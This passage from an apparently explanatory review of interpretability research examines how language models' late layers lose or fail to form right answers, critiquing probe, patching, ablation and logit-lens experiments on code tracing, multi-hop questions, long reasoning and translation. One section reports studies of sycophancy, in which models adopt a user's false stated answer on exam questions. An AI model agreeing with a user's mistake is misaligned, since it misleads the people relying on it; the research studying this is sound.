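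The Resolved controls were right before blending, and a procedure that improved every run would leave them right. Their higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that blending isn't a general correction procedure, though Chen and colleagues take it as such. The controls do measure how often blending makes right answers wrong. At $k = 2$, this happened to 4 per cent of the controls in Value Tracking and 40 per cent in Computing. If these rates held for every Overprocessed and Resolved run in the benchmark, blending would correct about 2,800 wrong answers and make about 1,700 right ones wrong. At $k = 6$, fewer than half of the controls stayed right in most tasks.

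A more useful control would blend in a state from an unrelated program, or weaken two other layers by the same amount. The scoring could also inflate the recovery rate. According to the first version of the paper, the model's answer in this test was the most probable of the ten digits. A run that originally ended in a word could count as restored only because words were no longer allowed. This may not be rare, since 28 of 112 Overprocessed runs in another of the study's samples ended in something other than a digit.

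### Re-injecting an early state into Unresolved runs

Unresolved runs have no FJC, so the researchers used the state from FPCL, the first layer where the probe is right. They blended it into layer 24, 25 or 26 with the same 30 per cent weight. At layer 24, this restored the right answer in 38 per cent of Unresolved runs in Conditional, 34 per cent in Value Tracking, 30 per cent in Loop and 22 per cent in each of the other three families. Between 84 and 100 per cent of the Resolved controls stayed right. The recovery rate changed little between target layers.

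Chen and colleagues conclude that some Unresolved runs contain usable information about the answer that the model hasn't finished processing. Another possibility, based on the same algebra, is that the blend increases the relative weight of the last few layers. FPCL comes at around layer 4 on average, so the blend removes 30 per cent of what some twenty layers have added. The FPCL state is presumably short compared with the state at layer 24, so the blend mostly shrinks the vector and hardly changes its direction. Each remaining block normalises its input, so it adds about as much as before, but to a vector that is almost a third shorter. The last few layers then count for up to $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, times as much as usual.

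Some of the recovery could come from this extra weight on the last layers and depend little on the information at FPCL. Multiplying the layer-24 state by 0.7 and adding nothing would test this. Another reason for caution is that, in one task family, complete replacement restored 22 per cent of the Unresolved runs although only 12 per cent of the controls stayed right.

The first version of the paper argues that each intervention's effects are consistent with its own category and inconsistent with the others. The experiments don't establish this, because the researchers never applied the same intervention to both kinds of failure. In Overprocessed runs, they blended in the FJC state soon after FJC, and in Unresolved runs, they blended in the FPCL state near the output. Both procedures mix an earlier state into a later one, and both help in a sizeable minority of runs or more. Re-injecting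 the FPCL state into Overprocessed runs would be a fairer test. If it helped just as often, response to intervention would be a poor reason to separate the categories.

### Which component pushes the wrong digit ahead

Experiments on particular late components give more direct evidence about what happens near the output. Chen and colleagues took the 82 Overprocessed runs with a decisive crossover, split the update at the crossover layer into its attention and MLP parts, and measured how much each part increased the wrong digit's logit relative to the right one's. Attention contributed more in 53 runs and the MLP in 29. Attention contributed more in all 32 runs whose crossover is at layer 22 or 23.

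These counts don't yet show that attention caused the errors. The researchers selected each layer because the wrong digit takes the lead there, so something at that layer had to favour it. They therefore removed the push itself. The direction that separates the two digits at the output is

$$d = \gamma \odot \big(W_U[\mathrm{wrong}] - W_U[\mathrm{right}]\big)$$

where $W_U[\cdot]$ is a digit's row in the output matrix, $\gamma$ is the scale of the final normalisation and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. From the attention output $a$ they subtracted the part that lies along $d$ and left the rest:

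$$a' = a - \frac{a\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

They repeated this with the MLP output, and with a random direction in place of $d$. The table gives the number of runs whose output became correct, calculated from the published percentages.

| Runs | Total | Attention, crossover layer | Attention, crossover to last layer | MLP, crossover layer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
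| Attributed to attention | 53 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Crossover at layer 22 or 23 | 32 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the runs attributed to attention, removing attention's push corrects 17 to 19 per cent, while removing the MLP's corrects 9.4 per cent. Over all 82 runs, however, removing the MLP's push at the crossover layer corrects slightly more runs than removing attention's, 13 against 11. Subtracting the runs attributed to attention leaves 29 attributed to the MLP, of which removing the MLP's push corrects 8 and removing attention's corrects 2. The attribution therefore helps to predict which removal will work.

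Removing attention's push is least effective at layers 22 and 23, where the evidence that attention causes the error looked strongest. It corrects one run in 32 there, or two if the removal continues to the last layer. The researchers explain that several late layers write the wrong answer, so no single removal undoes it. This is the redundancy problem again. The explanation is reasonable, but testing it requires removing the attention and MLP pushes together. A simpler explanation is that attention's push at one layer may also be too small to decide the answer. If the wrong digit finally leads by 2.0 and attention at one layer supplied 0.8 of that, the wrong digit still leads by about 1.2 without it.

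The random direction is a weak control. The model's vectors have 3,584 entries, and a random direction typically captures about $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 1.7 per cent, of a vector's length. Removing so little should change almost nothing, and doing so corrected no runs. Removing an equally large amount in an irrelevant direction would be a harder test. The experiment also covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show whether removing such late pushes would harm runs that end correctly.

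The researchers also compared the sparsity of the late states, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when fewer entries account for most of the vector's magnitude. Overprocessed runs score slightly higher than Resolved ones. The largest difference is 0.049, for Function Call at layer 24, while the difference in Value Tracking is at most 0.005. They treat the higher sparsity as a correlate of overprocessing, not a cause.

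The late reversal appears in all 16 models, but the component behind it varies. The researchers kept the attribution only for the 12 models in which the logit lens at the last layer matches the real output on at least 90 per cent of runs. On average, attention was the larger contributor in 67 per cent of late crossovers in the Qwen2.5 base models, 51 per cent in Qwen2.5-Coder, 25 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder and 13 per cent in the Llama family. The DeepSeek-Coder figure comes from one model and the Llama figure from two models of about 7 billion parameters, so the contrast could reflect size or training as much as architecture. Whatever the cause, a fix aimed at late attention in one model may do little in another.

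Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a limit that applies to such findings. An ablation supports a claim about its effect on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the ablated component is the one place where the behaviour arises.

### When removing heads helps for an unexpected reason

A large, repeatable improvement after removing part of a model can still be misleading. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied four tasks in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. In one task, the prompt says where two people live and then asks about one of them, such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Xu picked the five attention heads in Pythia 1B that stood out for attending to the right city and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy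 rose by 37.4 points, from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent. Removing random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

Four of the five heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is, so the five may not be turning right answers into wrong ones. Such attention sinks are common in language models, and more than half of all heads in Pythia 1B are of this kind. According to Xu, these heads added a strong signal of their own that competed with the answer, and their attention to the cities was secondary. When Xu excluded first-token heads and picked the next five by the same rule, removing those five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

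The heads did interfere with the task, so the causal result is sound, but it doesn't show that they were working on the question. Pythia already preferred the right city to the other one in 73.2 per cent of prompts, while its accuracy was 49.0 per cent. In about a quarter of prompts, then, it ranked the right city above the wrong one but some other token above both. Part of the gain may come from making the model more likely to name a city at all.

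Removing first-token heads is not a general fix. In OLMo 1B, all five selected heads are first-token heads, but removing them one at a time shows that three help the task, one hurts it and one has no real effect. Xu therefore recommends testing heads individually, although their effects can overlap. Removing any one of Pythia's five heads improves accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Those separate gains add up to at least 65 points, but removing all five together improves accuracy by only 37.4. Xu also warns that the Pythia result is the study's only clear case of heads that hurt a task.

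The random controls in this study show why an ablation needs a comparison. In OLMo 1B, removing five first-layer heads chosen for a task of continuing sequences, such as days of the week, lowered accuracy by 80.5 points. Removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, because damage to almost any head in that layer reduces accuracy. Xu also found that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared the same main group of heads at a similar strength, which fits the variation between model families in the code study.

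### Loops and the same steps written out

In programs with two variables that depend on each other, like `a` and `b` in the first section's program, 33.5 per cent of Loop runs are Resolved, compared with 14.6 per cent of Loop-unrolled runs. Chen and colleagues compared 107 matched pairs of these programs. The two programs in each pair had the same starting values, updates and answer.

The two versions stay close through layer 21. The correct digit then has a higher logit in the loop version, by up to 2.76 at layer 26. Over layers 22 to 27, the MLPs add 1.34 to the loop version's advantage and attention subtracts 0.97, for a net gain of only 0.37. Either the last layer removes most of the advantage, or the normalisation in the logit lens keeps the separate contributions from adding up exactly.

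To test the MLPs, the researchers took 70 unrolled runs that gave wrong answers and replaced component outputs with those from the matching loop runs. The two versions differ in their logits for the right digit, and "gap closed" is the share of that difference that the replacement removes.

| Inserted into the unrolled run | Rise in the right digit's logit | Gap closed | Outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
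| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26, matching loop run | 0.87 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, matching loop run | 0.47 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output at layer 26, matching loop run | 0.17 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, unrelated run | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

Closing 82.6 per cent of the gap still leaves 57 of the 70 outputs wrong. The gap compares the right digit's logit between two runs, whereas the output depends on whether that logit is the highest in one run. A rise of 0.87 isn't enough if the wrong digit's logit is 2.0 higher. The matching loop run may also be wrong, as loops are far from reliable in this condition. *Position* (2026) lists unstated assumptions behind interpretability methods, including that the chosen measure reflects the property of interest. Here the logit gap is a reasonable measure of the loop's advantage but a poor measure of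 whether the answer is right.

The unrelated donor replaced the MLP output at layer 26 alone, so its 29.5 per cent should be compared with the 59.8 per cent from the matched single-layer transfer, not the 82.6 per cent from the transfer at both layers. About half of the single-layer effect therefore occurs even when the MLP output comes from an unrelated program. The first version of the paper claimed in its main text that the attention and random-donor controls "do nothing", although its appendix already gave the 29.5 per cent. The claim is true of outputs, since neither control corrected any, but the matched single-layer transfer corrected only one. Testing an unrelated donor at both layers would show how much of the 82.6 per cent, and how many of the 13 corrections, depend on the matching program.

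The experiment still provides evidence that the late MLPs' output in the loop version favours the right digit, and in some runs this output is enough to correct the unrolled version. Chen and colleagues limit this conclusion to this model and to programs with two linked variables. It remains unexplained why the word `for` would make the output favour the right digit more strongly.

### Patches that work by an unused route

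A patch can also succeed by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patches that change a hidden state along only one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a minimal example with three coordinates. The first differs between two inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second can affect the output but is the same for both inputs. The third carries the difference that the model uses.

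In an invented example, input A has the state (4, 0, 1), input B has the state (0, 0, −1), and the output is the sum of the last two coordinates. A gives +1 and B gives −1. Suppose B is patched with A's value along the diagonal between the first two coordinates, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). B's state becomes (2, 2, −1) and its output becomes +1, the same as A's. This effect comes from the second coordinate, which plays no part in the normal processing of either input, while the third coordinate is unchanged. The patch therefore makes it look as though $v$ holds the deciding feature when it doesn't.

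Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this illusion in language models. In a task about names in a sentence, a single direction in one MLP layer seemed to carry the names' positions, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers and consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues dispute how common the illusion is in practice.

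Copying a whole state avoids this problem, because replacing B's state with all of A's would also copy the zero in the second coordinate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point more generally. Chen and colleagues' transfers around FJC move whole states between matching layers, so the problem doesn't apply to them in this form. But the blends combine states from different layers, and a coordinate that is normally inactive at the higher layer may be active at the lower one.

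Patching, like setting a head to zero, may create a state that the model would never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this happens with a wide range of intervention methods. The further a patched state is from the original, the harder its effect is to interpret. This is one reason to give little weight to the poor results of full replacement.

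Projecting out the direction $d$ also changes a state along one direction only, but the output matrix reads $d$ by construction, so $d$ is certainly connected to the output. It is less certain where the wrong digit formed, because attention may have carried it from another position, where it formed several layers earlier. If a head at layer 22 copies a 6 that the model miscalculated elsewhere in the program, removing the head's push can correct the output just as well as if the head had introduced the error.

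## Late failures in other tasks: flattery, multi-step reasoning and translation

Chen and colleagues worked with short programs and one-digit answers, which makes it easy to specify the right answer and train a probe for it. Other researchers have examined the layers of models that agree with a user's mistake, go wrong in a long chain of steps, fail to connect two facts, or answer a question correctly in English but not in Chinese. In each case, the researchers claim that the model has the right answer, or part of it, before it gives a wrong one. The late layers may overwrite a finished answer, or they may only output a wrong answer that formed earlier. The model may also run out of layers before it finishes computing, or reach the right concept but fail to turn it into the required word.

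### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Language models often adopt a user's stated opinion, even a false one, and researchers call this sycophancy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In one condition they put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before the question, always naming a wrong option picked at random. The models chose the user's option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. First-person opinions ("I believe") produced more agreement than third-person ones ("they believe").

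The 63.7 per cent includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure how often they lose right answers. A model that guessed at random would agree with the user a quarter of the time.

To find the depth at which the user's option takes over, the researchers applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At each layer they took the logits of the four option letters and computed a Decision Score for the correct option and for the user's:

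$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{min}}{l_{max} - l_{min}}$$

where $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, and $l_{min}$ and $l_{max}$ are the lowest and highest of the four. Up to about layer 10 the scores look much the same with and without the opinion. They diverge between layers 16 and 19, and from around layer 19 the user's option dominates.

With the opinion in the prompt, the correct option on average never gains a strong lead at any layer, although the word "overridden" suggests that it leads for a while and then loses. Wang and colleagues also write that the opinion prevents a preference based on facts from emerging. They compare two prompts, but identifying overthinking requires comparing two layers of the same run. The correct option may still lead and then lose in some individual runs, since an average can hide them.

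The Decision Score is also a poor measure of how strongly a layer favours an option, because it always gives 1 to the highest option and 0 to the lowest, however close they are. Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 produce the same four scores as 2, 5, 8 and 11. And because the lens decodes only the option letters, it would miss cases where a model represents "Ottawa" as the answer at layer 14 but hasn't yet matched it to option C. A linear probe for the correct option might find such cases.

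Wang and colleagues then swapped hidden states between the two prompts. Copying the state from the plain prompt into the run with the opinion cut Llama's agreement by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47 per cent. They present this as proof that late representations cause sycophancy. However, they made the swap at layer 32, Llama's last. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow it, so copying the state at the answer position amounts to copying the other run's answer. The result would be the same wherever the wrong preference had formed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they used layer 27, the last or second-to-last of its 28 layers. Swaps at layers 10, 16 and 19 of Llama would test the claim much better.

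On this evidence, a wrong answer takes hold from about the middle of the network, before a right one has formed. GPT-J showed a similar pattern with false examples, but the pattern may vary between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement about facts with agreement about opinions. Gemma-3-12B-IT represents the two in a fairly unified way, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the turning point, represents them more separately.

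### Reasoning over more steps than in training

A model that can multiply short numbers may fail on longer ones, even though the procedure is the same. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in seven tasks, including multiplication, counting objects and a parity puzzle in which the model tracks an even-or-odd state through 10 to 50 actions described in words. The models write out their steps, so an error can unfold over hundreds of forward passes. To study the error at the level of layers, the researchers found the first wrong token in the written steps and examined the forward pass that produced it.

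Some loss of accuracy on longer problems is unavoidable. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes 90 per cent of ten-step problems without error but only 61 per cent of fifty-step problems. However, as problems grew longer, one or two types of error per task accounted for most of the lost accuracy, while the rate of other errors changed little. In the fifty-step parity puzzle, 78.6 per cent of errors came from recalling the wrong name.

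In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the heads that write the answer into the residual stream lie mainly in layers 20 to 26. Li and colleagues found that six of the ten strongest heads for right predictions were also among the ten strongest for wrong ones. When they decoded the output of two of these six heads in failed cases, the wrong token ranked 2.47 on average and the right token 4.33, out of the whole vocabulary, so the late heads carry both answers at once. On average, both tokens rise into the top ten over the same late layers, and the right token is not near the top alone in any earlier stretch.

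The imbalance seems to start in much lower layers. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero, at every position in the text, and measured the change in the final probabilities. Some heads in the lowest layers were necessary for any sensible prediction, right or wrong. Others mainly supported the wrong token. In the parity puzzle, removing any one of four such heads raised the right token's probability by about 0.6 on average in failed cases. Three of these heads are in the first layer, and the fourth is in layer 13.

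That is a large effect for a single head. In the code study, removing late attention's push towards the wrong digit corrected only a small share of outputs. The result calls for caution, though, because zeroing a first-layer head disturbs everything above it, and in Xu's study even random first-layer removals did great damage. Li and colleagues also found that the model is less certain at the positions where it errs, so a large enough disturbance might change the output there whatever the head normally does.

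Three of their results count against this. On fresh samples from the parity and multiplication tasks, removing single heads of this kind shifted failed predictions towards the right token and left correct predictions largely intact. They also tried forbidding the model's original token and drawing another. This helped slightly on parity but did considerable damage on multiplication, so the gain from removing heads doesn't come from just picking a different token. After a successful removal, 14 of the 15 heads that most support the right answer are the same as in ordinary correct predictions, so the removal apparently lets the model use a mechanism it already had.

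Li and colleagues built a correction method on this. Whenever the next-token distribution is unusually uncertain, a small classifier picks three heads from a shortlist of eight to ten. The method removes each of the three in a separate run and takes a majority vote. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Unmodified | Automatic correction | Correction at known error positions |
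|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 37.5 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 80.5 | 82.1 | 86.1 |

The last column relies on an oracle that identifies where the model will go wrong, so it is an upper limit, like Kaya and colleagues' 75 per cent. With only 100 problems per task, Qwen3's gain of 1.6 points could be due to chance. LLaMA3 got none of the multiplication problems right in any of the three conditions, perhaps because it has no correct signal on them that a removal could recover.

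The failure is best described as a wrong signal that forms early and competes with the right one until late heads write out the result, so it doesn't fit overthinking well, even though the answer appears late. Jiao and colleagues' experiments with one bad example in the prompt suggest something similar, since removing heads in the early and middle layers helped there too.

### Questions that need two facts

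Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two lookups. The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom researchers call the bridge entity, and from him to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected 82,020 questions of this form and tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families. They discarded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance if it still produced "Yoko Ono" without the song title. To study failures, they kept only questions where the model got each step right separately but the combination wrong, which left 202 to 595 per model.

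"Hopping Too Late" uses Patchscopes to read the hidden states, moving a state into a prompt that asks for a description of an entity. On average, the bridge entity becomes readable in the lower layers, at the last token of the song title, and the final answer becomes readable later, at the last token of the whole question. This order suggests the explanation in the paper's title, that by the time the model has found John Lennon, only upper layers remain, and these may not store the fact about his spouse.

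If this is right, the bridge entity should appear at a later layer in failed questions than in successful ones. The table shows the average layer at which the entity first becomes readable, and two percentages for the failed questions.

| Model | Bridge entity, successful questions | Bridge entity, failed questions | Right answer readable at the last token, failed questions | Corrected by back-patching at the last token |
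|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 47% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 33% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 40% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 50% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 65% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 52% | 62% |

The delay is clear only in LLaMA 3 8B, where it is three layers out of 32. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in the failed questions. Lateness may explain some failures, but judging by these averages, it doesn't seem to be the general cause.

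In a third to two thirds of the failed questions, Biran and colleagues could read the right final answer from the last token's state at some layer, but the model still gave a different answer. In some of these cases, later layers may have overwritten the right answer. The test is generous, though, because it counts a success if any of three sampled descriptions names the entity, with the state inserted at any layer. And if the state holds only "John Lennon" and "spouse", the layers above the insertion point may do the second lookup themselves.

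The intervention, back-patching, gives the model more layers to work with. Biran and colleagues take a state from, say, layer 20, run the same prompt again, and put that state in place of the one at layer 8. The layers above 8 then process it a second time. Back-patching at one or the other of the two tokens corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of failed questions, depending on the model.

Those rates count a question as corrected if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of producing the answer by luck, 39 per cent of failed questions would count as corrected. The pairs surely aren't independent, and a model is far less likely to produce "Yoko Ono" by luck than a single digit, so luck can't explain all the corrections. But patches from an unrelated question would have shown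 how much luck contributed. The finding that 100 per cent of successful questions stayed right depends on the same counting rule, since one harmless pair is enough. Biran and colleagues say this is not a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work. They expect writing out the intermediate step to be far more effective, which makes sense on their account because every written token starts a new pass through the lower layers.

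Later work has partly supported them. *Back Attention* (2025) finds that the model it examines uses layers 20 to 31 to get from an entity and a relation to the next entity. When the model fails a question, it picks up information about the bridge entity only at layer 28. Only the last few layers can then use that information, and the model tends to answer "John Lennon". *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) shows theoretically that a model that looks up one entity after another through its layers needs more depth as the number of steps grows.

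*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) explains the success of back-patching by weak recall in the lower layers instead of lateness. On this view, inserting a deeper state makes the relevant entities more likely to come up. Both accounts predict that back-patching helps. Telling them apart would require strengthening recall in the lower layers or adding depth, but not both.

The cause may also lie in training. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, stores a fact as an answer to output, whereas the second lookup needs it as an entity. When new facts are stored in the form the model reads, it combines them more often than it combines facts it already knew. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models barely begin to answer two-step questions about birth years, which are about the simplest kind, at 8 billion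 parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. A model that never learned to get from the first fact to the second wouldn't gain much from extra layers when it answers.

Unfinished computation remains a reasonable description of some of these failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work more cautiously, reporting that models often retrieve the bridge entity correctly but their higher layers don't use it. That leaves open whether the entity arrives too late, too weakly or in the wrong form.

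### Answers that fail to become the right word

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that models settle on a concept before a language in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They gave Llama-2 models four French words with Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. Under the logit lens, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent has noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of "flower" then rises sharply, and the Chinese word overtakes it near the last layer. The paper describes three phases, in which the hidden state moves from an input space through a concept space to an output space.

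They caution that this doesn't mean the model first translates into English. The concept space may lie closer to English than to other languages, because almost 90 per cent of Llama-2's training text is English. They also avoided the tuned lens, because it is trained to match the final output and would tend to show the Chinese word at the layers where "flower" is the most probable word. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, tested the account by patching states from one prompt into another, and their results suggest that Llama-2 handles language and concept separately.

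If there are two stages, a model can fail at either. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, 108 combinations in all. They read the last ten layers with the logit lens and counted the concept as found if any of those layers except the final one gave a correct word in any language other than the source language. They then computed the share of final failures in which the concept had been found. If a model gets 100 of 400 words right and the concept is found for 200 of the other 300, the share is 67 per cent.

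This share is more than half for 65 per cent of the language pairs with Aya-23 and 78 per cent with Llama-3.1. Llama-3.1's share is 91.1 per cent from Spanish into Marathi. Aya-23's share averages only 17.5 per cent when the source language is Telugu, because the middle layers rarely contain the concept. In a smaller test on four pairs, the concept appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B about as often as in those of the 8B model, but the larger model produced the right word more often.

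The count is lenient because it allows matches in many languages and at several layers, although a random word is much less likely to be right than a random digit. A larger problem is that Bafna and colleagues made no intervention, so all of this depends on the logit lens. A model may never have learned the word in a language it saw little of in training, in which case the late layers have lost nothing. The two stages aren't fully separate either. With Spanish as the source, Aya-23's middle layers find the concept at a rate 32.9 points higher when the target is English than when it is Amharic.

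Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, studied factual questions and did intervene. They used a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, testing LLaMA2-7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M in 7. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 ranks the English word "Ottawa" first in its middle layers but then outputs the Chinese word for "Toronto". On average across the wrong answers, the correct answer also rises in the middle layers, and a wrong answer in the target language overtakes it in the last few.

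Wang, Adel and colleagues call this a failure of language transition. But Toronto is a different city from Ottawa, and a pure conversion error would give Ottawa misspelt or in the wrong script. The late layers may instead add a competing answer, perhaps because Chinese texts about Canada mention Toronto more. That would be much closer to an overwritten answer than anything in the word translation task, but the logit lens alone can't show which explanation is right.

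For the intervention, Wang, Adel and colleagues replaced the last layers with a linear function:

$$h_N \approx W h_n + b$$

Here $n$ is layer 30 for LLaMA2 and layer 21 for BLOOM, and $N$ is the last layer. They estimated $W$ and $b$ separately for each language, from 25 facts per type of question that the model already answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.47 to 76.08 per cent in LLaMA2 and from 43.24 to 51.67 per cent in BLOOM. Fine-tuning on the same number of facts barely helped LLaMA2 and made BLOOM worse.

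So the last layers do some harm on balance, though LLaMA2's shortcut skips only two of them, and the change of language begins at layer 28. The gain could also arise because many types of question have few possible answers, such as the continents, and a function fitted to correct answers may push the output towards the usual ones. Testing the function on types of question left out of the fitting would check this. Stopping early is no substitute for the shortcut. A middle layer that favours "Ottawa" has the right concept but not yet the answer to a question in Chinese, and when the researchers ran the top tokens from the same layers through a translation program, accuracy fell to 13.93 per cent for LLaMA2 and 15.68 per cent for BLOOM.

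### The cases compared

None of these failures can be sorted directly into the code study's four categories, because those categories depend on FJC, and finding FJC requires both a trained probe and context-stripped decoding on the same hidden states. Biran and colleagues came closest to context-stripped decoding by using Patchscopes, but they trained no probe. The descriptions in the last column are therefore looser than "Overprocessed" or "Unresolved".

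| Task | Reading of the layers | Intervention | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false opinion | Logit lens: the right option never leads strongly | State swap at or near the last layer, which can't locate the cause | Wrong answer formed before a right one (depth from the logit lens only) |
| Long written reasoning | Logit lens: right and wrong tokens rise together in late layers | Removing single heads, mostly in the first layer, restores many right tokens | Wrong signal formed early |
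| Two-fact questions | Patchscopes: bridge entity readable early, right answer readable in 33–65% of failures | Back-patching with the best pair of layers corrects 32–66% | Unfinished computation in some cases, possibly overwritten answers in others |
| Word translation | Logit lens: right concept in another language | None | Failed conversion, or a word the model never learned (logit lens only) |
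| Factual questions in several languages | Logit lens: right concept first, then a wrong answer in the target language | Linear shortcut past the last layers adds 4.6 points (LLaMA2) and 8.4 points (BLOOM) | Failed conversion or overwritten answer |

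## When later layers correct a wrong intermediate answer

Much of the evidence on two-fact questions, long reasoning and translation comes from answers that ended wrong. Such samples can show later layers losing right answers, but they leave out runs in which later layers replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Whether the later layers help on balance depends on both:

$$A_{final} = A_{middle} + \mathrm{gained} - \mathrm{lost}$$

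Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and we read its answer at layer 20 as well as at the end.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right at layer 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong at layer 20 | 25 | 25 |

The layers after layer 20 lose 10 right answers but correct 25 wrong ones. Overthinking therefore accounts for 10 of the 35 final errors, but stopping at layer 20 for every question would lower accuracy from 65 to 50. A study of only the 35 errors would include all 10 lost answers but miss the 25 corrections.

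A small net change in accuracy can also result from many gains and losses. In VGG-16, the layers after the last internal classifier got about 4 per cent of the images right for the first time, but accuracy still fell by 0.7 points, so they must have turned nearly 5 per cent from right to wrong.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives the figures for a similar calculation on text. For a 12-layer model and 204,800 tokens, it reports the tuned lens's accuracy after each layer and the share of tokens that the lens gets right there for the first time. Accuracy rises at every layer, from 9.0 per cent after the first to 39.0 per cent after the last. The first-time shares add up to 46.9 per cent, so the lens gets 7.9 per cent of tokens right at some layer but wrong after the last. Over the last three layers, accuracy rises by 9.3 points while the lens gets 12.6 per cent of tokens right for the first time,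 so at least 3.3 per cent of tokens must also go from right to wrong.

*RAEE* (2024), which proposes early exit as a way to correct errors, reports that exiting at the right middle layer could correct 90.66 per cent of wrong final predictions. It doesn't count how many correct predictions the same exits would make wrong. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (2022) had already proposed measuring underthinking alongside overthinking in image classifiers with several exits.

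A sudden late change in a model's prediction isn't in itself a sign of failure. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) examined models that take in both images and text, including cases where the two conflict. Predictions changed abruptly at similar depths in failed conflict cases and in cases without conflict, but the direction of the change differed. The prediction moved towards the image or held steady in 89 per cent of correctly answered conflict cases and 91 per cent of cases without conflict.

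### How often early guesses change

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured how often models keep their early predictions. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to read four models' next-word predictions. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens are among the ten most common in the corpus, compared with about a third after the last layer. Across the models, roughly 60 to 80 per cent of early top-ranked tokens differ from the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine", because early layers predict common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

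Their count includes every change, whether or not the new word is right. The rising accuracy in *Darkness Visible* suggests that more of these changes help than hurt, at least in that model.

"Guess" may also be too strong a word for the early predictions. If a state contained no information about the context, a tuned lens would do best to return the average token frequencies, with perhaps 5 per cent for "the". "The" would then rank first every time, even though the lens gave 95 per cent to other tokens, so taking only the top-ranked token makes near-total uncertainty look like a choice. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a simple training bias unlikely, but we would expect the same result if the lens were accurate and the early states contained little information.

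Default answers also appear in tasks with fixed options. By about the middle of the network, the valid options have reached the top ranks, and the later layers determine which one the model gives. When Gupta and colleagues moved a state from a film-review prompt into an exam question at an early layer, the model still answered with an option letter. When they moved it at a layer after the transition, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

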